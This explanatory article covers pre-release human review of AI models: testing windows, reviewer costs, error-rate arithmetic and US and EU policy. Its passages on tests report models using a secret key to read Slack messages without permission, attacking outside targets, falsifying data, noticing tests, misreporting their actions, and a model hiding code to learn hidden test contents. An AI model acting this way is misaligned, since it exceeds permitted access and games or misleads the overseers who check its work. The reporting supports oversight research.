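# Human review of AI systems before release: how time, cost and quality trade off

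## What do people review before an AI system is released?

Pre-release review is the work of testing an AI model and judging the results before its developer releases it to the public. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text and, increasingly, act on a computer by running code, browsing websites, sending messages and placing orders. Reviewers want to know what a model can do, how often it goes wrong, and whether the developer's protections against misuse hold up. Someone then makes the release decision, which is whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with limits. Longer and more thorough review catches more faults, but it costs money and delays the release.

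Programs run the tests, and other language models score many of the answers. People choose the tests, attack the model by hand, read the difficult cases and decide what the scores mean.

### From checkpoint to decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI documented its testing at length. Like any other model, it began as a series of checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. Reviewers often get a late checkpoint instead of the finished product, and the two can differ.

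According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's tests, Astra first had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and permissions, before internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period before offering it more widely to staff as a coding agent. Monitoring software watched every run in which Astra used tools and paged employees when something looked wrong. The person who answered the page reviewed that run and decided whether to stop it.

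Other staff tested what harm Astra could do if misused. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, its highest level of concern. Part of the evidence came from security experts who had Astra try to break into a web browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not give the model any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A program that only checked for a working attack would have recorded a success at hour 29 and missed the flaw in the test.

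Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. OpenAI ran automated attacks and hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. Unlike ordinary users, the firms' testers could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. They gave OpenAI records of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix what they found. None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

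Expert graders read what a model produces and judge how good or dangerous it is. This differs from red teaming, where people try to break a protection, though the same specialists may do both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a version of the model that never refuses, then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. They looked at whole conversations and filled in a survey.

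External evaluators are testers outside the developer, such as companies, nonprofits and government institutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they can confirm the developer's own tests, test the same claims by different methods, or add expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio tested biological knowledge and the security company Irregular tested hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in models, examined how Astra behaves. People still read the answers because a high score may not mean that an answer would work in practice. One Astra response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on a test of evading screening for dangerous DNA orders, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan was efficient and reliable enough to work.

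Evaluators depend on the developer for access. OpenAI pays evaluators who accept payment, regardless of their results, and reviews their publications before they appear. In November 2026 it expanded access by agreeing to let four organisations, including Apollo, work with its internal checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

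All this evidence then goes to a committee and from there to an executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

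Astra followed this process, with a Safeguards Report, then the group's recommendation, then leadership's approval. The procedure may change soon, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have policies that define levels of dangerous capability and require stronger protections for models that reach them. Anthropic calls these levels Capability Thresholds, and Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels. METR, an independent evaluator, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists both companies among the nine that set conditions for halting a deployment when protections are not ready. All twelve policies provide for some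 form of internal or external oversight.

Developers do restrict or cancel releases. OpenAI at first opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers. Later that September it scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not always report truthfully what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

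### An output, a rate and a release

Reviewers make three separate judgements that people often confuse. Someone who reads a single output judges whether that answer or action is faulty. Someone who scores a sample estimates how often outputs are faulty. Whoever decides on release judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

One of the Astra tests contains all three. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra write a new ending. An automated monitor rated each ending for misconduct from 0 to 4, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case rated 3, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Whether this was a fault depends on what the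 user had allowed, which a reviewer can only find out by reading the conversation. In this case, the conversation contained no explicit permission.

The monitor rated 34 of the endings 3 or higher, or 0.063%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such ratings on the same tasks. These rates may not hold for other tasks, and OpenAI treats the result more as a signal about internal use than as a measure of safety among the public. Rates can also vary widely with the instructions, as the UK institute found when it ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

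Even an accurate rate doesn't settle whether to release a model. At 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the flagged actions do, who can use the model, and whether anything stops the worst of them in time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, therefore calls for a judgement based on all the evidence, with safety margins. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may treat the threshold as crossed. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further protections.

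A low rate of misbehaviour can also be weak evidence. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But in 41% of samples, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test. Apollo, which had three days in all, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

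### Latency, cost and quality

Latency is the time from handing something over for review to getting a usable verdict, including any waiting. If an expert needs an hour to grade a conversation but cannot start until Thursday, the latency includes the wait until Thursday. Cost covers reviewers' pay, computing and the time of the staff who organise the review. The review window is the calendar time reviewers have with a model before the release decision. It limits latency, because a verdict that arrives after the window closes cannot affect the decision.

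Measuring the quality of a review takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share they don't flag. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. The number of missed faults and false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are faulty.

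Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer who reads them all with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% would catch 14 of the 20 faulty outputs and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 flags, or 22%, point to a real fault. Someone has to check all 63 to find them, and the reviewer missed six other faults. If the base rate were 0.2%, the same reviewer would raise about 51 flags, of which one or two would be real. Severe misconduct is rarer still. OpenAI reports that its monitor has given the top rating, level 4, only by mistake or in artificial cases made to test it.

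The example also shows why a count of flags makes a poor estimate of the fault rate. The reviewer flagged 6.3% of the outputs, three times the true 2%. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate:

(0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify the six missed faults. It also fails if the reviewer's error rates are guesses, which they often are.

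Time, cost and quality trade off because reviewers can read only so much carefully before a given date. If careful reading takes three minutes per output, the 1,000 outputs need 50 hours of work. With two working days until release, one reviewer has 16 hours and must read each output in under a minute, which meets the date but makes the review hurried. The developer could instead add three reviewers. It would then have to pay four people, who would need a shared definition of a fault, some outputs in common to check that they agree, and someone to settle disagreements. The developer could also move the release date.

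The Astra documents show signs of this time pressure. The UK institute wrote that limited testing time had made its analysis of whether people could monitor the model less thorough, and it could not finish the part of that work that involved Astra acting as an agent. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk, so the committee has to take delay into account. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

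Starting review earlier eases the time pressure, but it means testing a less finished checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model, which is often hard to arrange.

### A firm that puts an agent to work

Most organisations that face a release decision buy a model rather than build one, and must decide whether to let it act as an agent while employees check what it does. For example, an insurer might want an agent to answer customers' letters. The single output is one drafted reply, which a claims handler judges. The rate is the share of bad drafts in a trial. A manager makes the release decision, which covers whether to use the agent at all, which actions it may take alone, and which need approval.

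With the error rates of the worked example, six faulty letters in every thousand would reach customers, and staff would hold back or rewrite 49 good ones. The insurer's check also delays every letter, including the 931 good ones the handler passed, whereas a developer's review delays one launch. Once the agent seems reliable, the insurer will want to drop some of the checking, and it will then rely on its trial having measured the fault rate well.

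OpenAI tested a common arrangement called a confirmation policy, which instructs the agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The tasks ran in mock workplace software, with ambiguous instructions designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates are higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work. The policy cut the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the share fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). An approval step helps only where the agent stops to ask, and how much it helps depends on the model and the kind of mistake.

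Astra also has monitoring that can pause a conversation and, if the firm sets it up, alert the firm's security staff. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not hold each action for inspection, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitoring takes effect. The insurer would still need a person to review payments and file deletions before they happen.

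## How much time do reviewers get?

Most external evaluators get between three days and four weeks with a new model before its release, judging by figures that developers and testers have published. European guidance recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and few of the published periods are that long. In the United States, access is voluntary, and a June 2026 executive order allows the government up to 30 days.

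### Published windows

Most rows in the table below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, which lists the testing periods that developers and testers have made public. Miclchen used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to collect them, then spot-checked and corrected the list. The list quotes system cards and testers' reports, but a single entry could be wrong because the model did most of the compiling. Two entries match other documents. METR reports that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, gives the same date for the start of the UK AI Security Institute's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

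The Future of Life Institute also recorded the longest continuous access that companies had given any external evaluator, relying largely on the companies' own survey answers. The table uses its figures for Google and xAI. The last row covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic declined to give the UK institute for testing before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body in the US Commerce Department.

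| Model and release date | Reviewer | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began 7 months before; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
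| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed outside groups | 3 to 5 weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed outside groups | Over 5 weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
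| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of testing | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
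| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days; no formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | Ticong |

The oldest rows are the hardest to compare with the rest. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not state how long any of them could use the model. The GPT-4o red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, continuing for about six weeks after the release on 13 May. They saw snapshots from different stages of training, so their work was closer to advice during development than to an inspection of a finished model.

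### Calendar days and working days

The number of days between access and release overstates the time for testing. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That period had 20 weekdays, counting the day of access but not the day of release. But METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, the 17th weekday, and said its evaluation took three weeks. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days is three working weeks.

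Short review windows lose a larger share of their days to weekends. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on the Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left 12 calendar days but only eight weekdays for testing, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than this. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including a weekend, to cover two checkpoints.

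Reviewers spend some of the remaining time on work other than testing, or on waiting for adequate access. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red teaming. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra but could send it large numbers of requests on only two of them. It still completed the 10,000 runs of its data-falsification test and 20,000 more with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra produced no false labels in those additional 20,000 runs. A tester with its software ready can therefore collect many results in a couple of days, but people need longer to work out what a surprising result means or to write a new test for it.

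### Which version, and who is already using it

A testing window can also end before the model is finished. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for its seven days, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. This lets testers start early and repeat their work on something close to the product. Apollo's Astra checkpoint was "near-final". xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the last round of safety tests.

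Pre-release review may also happen after a company has started using the model internally. OpenAI completed the external tests of GPT-5 after broad internal deployment, while xAI said it had finished Grok 4's before. A developer can do a short internal review before internal deployment. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an unofficial wiki and so a weak source, Anthropic kept the first deployable version of that model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. The team tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), looked for deliberate underperformance on tests, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff.

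### When testers withhold a verdict

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, explains that Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Anyone deciding on the release therefore had no judgement from Apollo, which is easy to mistake for a clean result. Apollo did report results for Astra, but it gave the low rates of misbehaviour little weight, partly because of the short testing window.

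More time would not have solved every problem that testers report. METR (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, its raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails, yet it called none of its main measurements robust. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

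METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether later models have merely learned to hide misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Have windows become shorter?

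Review times in the table follow no steady trend, partly because the testers do different work. METR's access to OpenAI's models grew from 6 and 12 days in September 2024 to four weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Codex-Max was a specialised coding model, which may explain some of the drop.

Anthropic has given the UK institute less time to test its recent models. The institute had seven days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. It tested Claude Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted form of Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, and Anthropic opened it only to selected US organisations.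 The institute could test it later, but, as Ticong points out, that would be too late to change safeguards before launch. In the same month a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute's access depends on the developer.

Undisclosed testing windows could bias the picture in either direction. Miclchen listed only models with a published duration and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. Testers who felt rushed have a reason to publish their dates, which would make the typical window look too short. The Future of Life Institute's figures are each company's longest window, which would make it look too long. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access it had but not how long the testing lasted. Anthropic's summaries for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each cover METR's work in one sentence,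 which says that METR's findings about AI research ability agreed with Anthropic's own. The published windows for 2026 are shorter than the longest ones of 2025, but they cover only a handful of models.

### Twenty business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closest to setting a rule on the length of reviews. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

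Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time, computing and staff, and need permission to store or analyse what the evaluators type.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for outside evaluations, also uses the 20-day figure, but only for "substantially novel systems", where it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary". A minor update could reasonably get less time under either document.

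Few of the windows in the table would meet a minimum of 20 business days. xAI's figure does, and Google's three to five weeks might. METR's access to GPT-5 does only if every weekday up to the day before release counts. The documented windows for 2026 are all shorter than 10 business days.

### What longer windows allow

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as one of three things a developer grants an evaluator, along with access to the model and information about it. It uses these to define three access levels, which it matches to three phrases in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". (Miclchen's list cites this paper as "Stein et al.")

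| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: send prompts, read answers and reasoning, switch off filters, use a version without refusals | Grey-box: also fine-tune the model, change how it samples words, see the probabilities of its words | White-box: also inspect and alter the model's internal states and training signals |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary statements about internal tests | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
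| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step-changes, or releases that hinge on the results |

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and red teaming to find obvious weaknesses and roughly gauge what a model can do. They usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or re-run a test that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and repeat their measurements often enough for the statistics to be reliable. This should reduce false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and also false positives, because evaluators can check alarming results.

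The paper bases this argument on how evaluators work and does not measure how many more faults an extra week uncovers. It also assumes the same number of staff throughout, so a longer window means more expert hours. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 fits the argument, since Apollo cited the time that developing experiments would take. The paper's text describes evaluators at Level 1, the lowest level, as lacking time to re-run tests or design their own, but its table gives them at least 20 business days, the same as Level 2. The paper also states that no frontier company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, which conflicts with xAI's survey answer of over five weeks. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot easily check its answer.

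Deeper access can partly make up for limited review time. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sees only the model's answers needs thousands of tries to estimate that rate with any confidence, while one who can see the probability the model gives each option can read the rate almost at once. Extra documents help less when time is short because testers have less time to read them. Charnock and colleagues warn against treating access, time and information as interchangeable, since some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from the outside however much information a tester has.

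Longer windows also require more of the developer's staff time for supervision, and the model may change so much during those 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer matches the released one. The paper nonetheless describes Level 2 as achievable for frontier companies today.

### The American 30 days

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it gained new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same day, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued that the president probably had no legal power to force developers into a review, but that developers might agree to let CAISI test their models two or three weeks before general release. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Ball and Frazier thought developers might agree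 partly because a company that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks would get bad publicity. They also wanted to give defenders time. If CAISI found that a model endangered hospitals or election offices, the government's cybersecurity agency could help them prepare before release.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that follows a similar plan. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The order doesn't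 set how long the partners have the model before public release. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The American order allows at most 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the minimum the European Code recommends. The order's designation also depends only on hacking ability, whereas the Code covers several kinds of risk.

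Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others on 4 August, but that the White House did not plan to publish it. Government reviews were already under way. OpenAI had worked with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google had given them Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release.

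Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) gathered reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined those terms. The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. A group of officials from different parts of the administration, rather than one agency, would run the review.

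Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints. Testers would then see nearly the same model as the public, but the full 30 days would fall at the end of development, when a delay is most visible and there is least time to fix anything. During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. A developer that relies on its newest model internally would lose much of that use for up to a month, which gives it a reason to want a short review or none.

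Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected from the other side that the arrangement amounted to licensing in secret. Because the framework is private and voluntary, the public may not be able to tell whether the government had a given model for 30 days, three days, or not at all.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and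 a board committee that receives their reports and sees that the company fixes problems. The accord doesn't specify how long any of these checks should take, so an outside evaluation could last three days or three months and still meet the commitment. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that the steps may later become law.

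## Where do the time and money go?

When people grade a model's outputs, their reading time is usually the largest cost of a review. Other costs include finding and training those people, running the model thousands of times, having developer staff help outside testers, and repeating work when the checkpoint changes. Developers publish little about what their release reviews cost. Better figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because researchers who pay experts to write or grade them often report the hours and the pay. This work is similar to a release review, though benchmark teams rarely have a launch deadline.

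### Expert hours

The time a person needs per output depends mostly on how much there is to read. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice to laypeople, two experts with law degrees spent 15 hours each deciding whether 800 consultations were complete or left out needed facts. If each expert read all 800, that is about 68 seconds per consultation. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three AI engineers took 68 minutes per case to compare two plans for testing an agent. They had to read the agent's source code and run records as well as both plans.

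The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on professional computer work, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts from 44 occupations wrote the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation ranked the models' work against a professional's, without labels to show which was which. For the 220 public tasks, each model produced three outputs per task and three graders judged each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

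A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median US wages. Later looks presumably go faster, since the grader already knows the files, but the average comparison still took over an hour. Grading one model therefore takes at least 2,000 hours and perhaps as many as 3,600, or roughly $94,000 to $170,000. Twenty experts working 30 hours a week would need three to six weeks, which is longer than most published review windows. The cost is probably higher than these estimates, because OpenAI used median wages and its graders were more experienced than the typical worker.

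Medical review is quicker per item, at least in planned time. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 consultations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. One doctor revised a draft written by a language model, and two others checked the result and graded a sample answer. The team planned an hour of doctors' time per case, not counting the final stage, in which the researchers, some of them doctors, settled the remaining disagreements.

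Some teams limit daily work to keep reviewers alert. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) used 15 specialists in photography and AI-generated images, who each worked on at most 30 images a day. At least three other experts checked every annotation. At that daily limit, a reviewer with 300 images needs at least ten days, and higher pay doesn't shorten the time.

| Project | What people did | People | Time per item | Pay |
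|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Judged whether a consultation was complete | 2 legal experts | About 68 seconds | $15 an hour |
| Hisada and colleagues | Adapted and checked a medical case | 1 doctor to revise, 2 to check | 30 minutes, then 15 for each check (planned) | About 11,000 yen a case |
| *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* | Compared two plans for testing an agent | 3 AI engineers | 68 minutes | Not stated |
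| Patwardhan and colleagues | Ranked finished professional work | 3 experts per output | 109 minutes on first look | About $47 an hour (median wages) |
| *Evaluating the Evaluators* | Labelled images and wrote questions about them | 15 image experts | At most 30 images a day | About $10 an hour, $15,000 in all |

One reading of a legal consultation costs about 28 cents at these rates, and one GDPval comparison costs about 300 times as much. A budget based on the number of outputs is therefore almost meaningless unless it also gives their length. An agent's work is among the more expensive to review because the reviewer has to follow what the agent did as well as read its final answer.

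This kind of work can take far longer than planned. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professional annotators designed and recorded 850 long computer tasks. The supplier had estimated 1,960 hours, but the work took 6,077.5, or 7.15 hours per task. The paper attributes the overrun to extra review rounds the team added while calibrating the work. Those rounds can't explain all of it, since annotation alone took 3,400 hours, more than the whole estimate.

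Experts can also overestimate how long tasks take. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark that drew on 256 professionals, experts who had not helped write a task carried out 96 of them from scratch. The tasks took an average of 1.37 hours each, compared with an estimated 1.70. The exercise also revealed minor faults in the instructions or marking criteria of 10% of the tasks, and the team then had to fix similar faults throughout the set.

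### Recruiting reviewers

Recruiting and training reviewers takes time before the review begins. OpenAI required at least four years of professional experience for GDPval and put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts it accepted averaged 14 years in their occupation. For the agent-testing study, each engineer had a two-hour training session with five practice cases and a calibration round, in which graders compare their scores and agree on a standard. A developer that keeps a pool of trained reviewers between releases can do this work before the review window opens.

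In a paid red-team contest, the developer pays for results instead of hours. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype set of filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. At GDPval's rate of $47 an hour, 3,000 hours of paid testing would have cost about $142,000. The developer saves money because the contestants bear the risk of finding nothing, but it can't control how many hours they put in or which weaknesses they look for. Two months is also longer than nearly every review window, so a contest suits a protection that the developer can test before the final model exists.

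### When someone checks every output

A firm that uses an agent pays for review as long as it keeps checking the agent's work. GDPval measured how much this takes out of the saving. Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time per task as

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

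The win rate is how often graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. Professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

With review and repairs included, using GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast and 1.18 times as cheap as doing the task by hand. Without them, it would look 90 times as fast and 474 times as cheap.

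| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model saves time only if its win rate is higher than the combined model and review time divided by the time an expert needs to do the task alone. With these averages, the threshold is about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is well below that, so an expert would have finished later with it than without it. Asking GPT-4o to try again added to the delay, because each new attempt took another 109 minutes to review.

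Review time also limits how much a very good model can save. Even if the model won every time and worked instantly, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. The work could be at most 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109), and its cost could fall by a factor of at most 4.2 (361 / 86). Making GPT-5 instant would have raised its speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.14, while halving the review time would have raised it to 1.32. To get past these limits, a firm has to check faster or leave some outputs unchecked.

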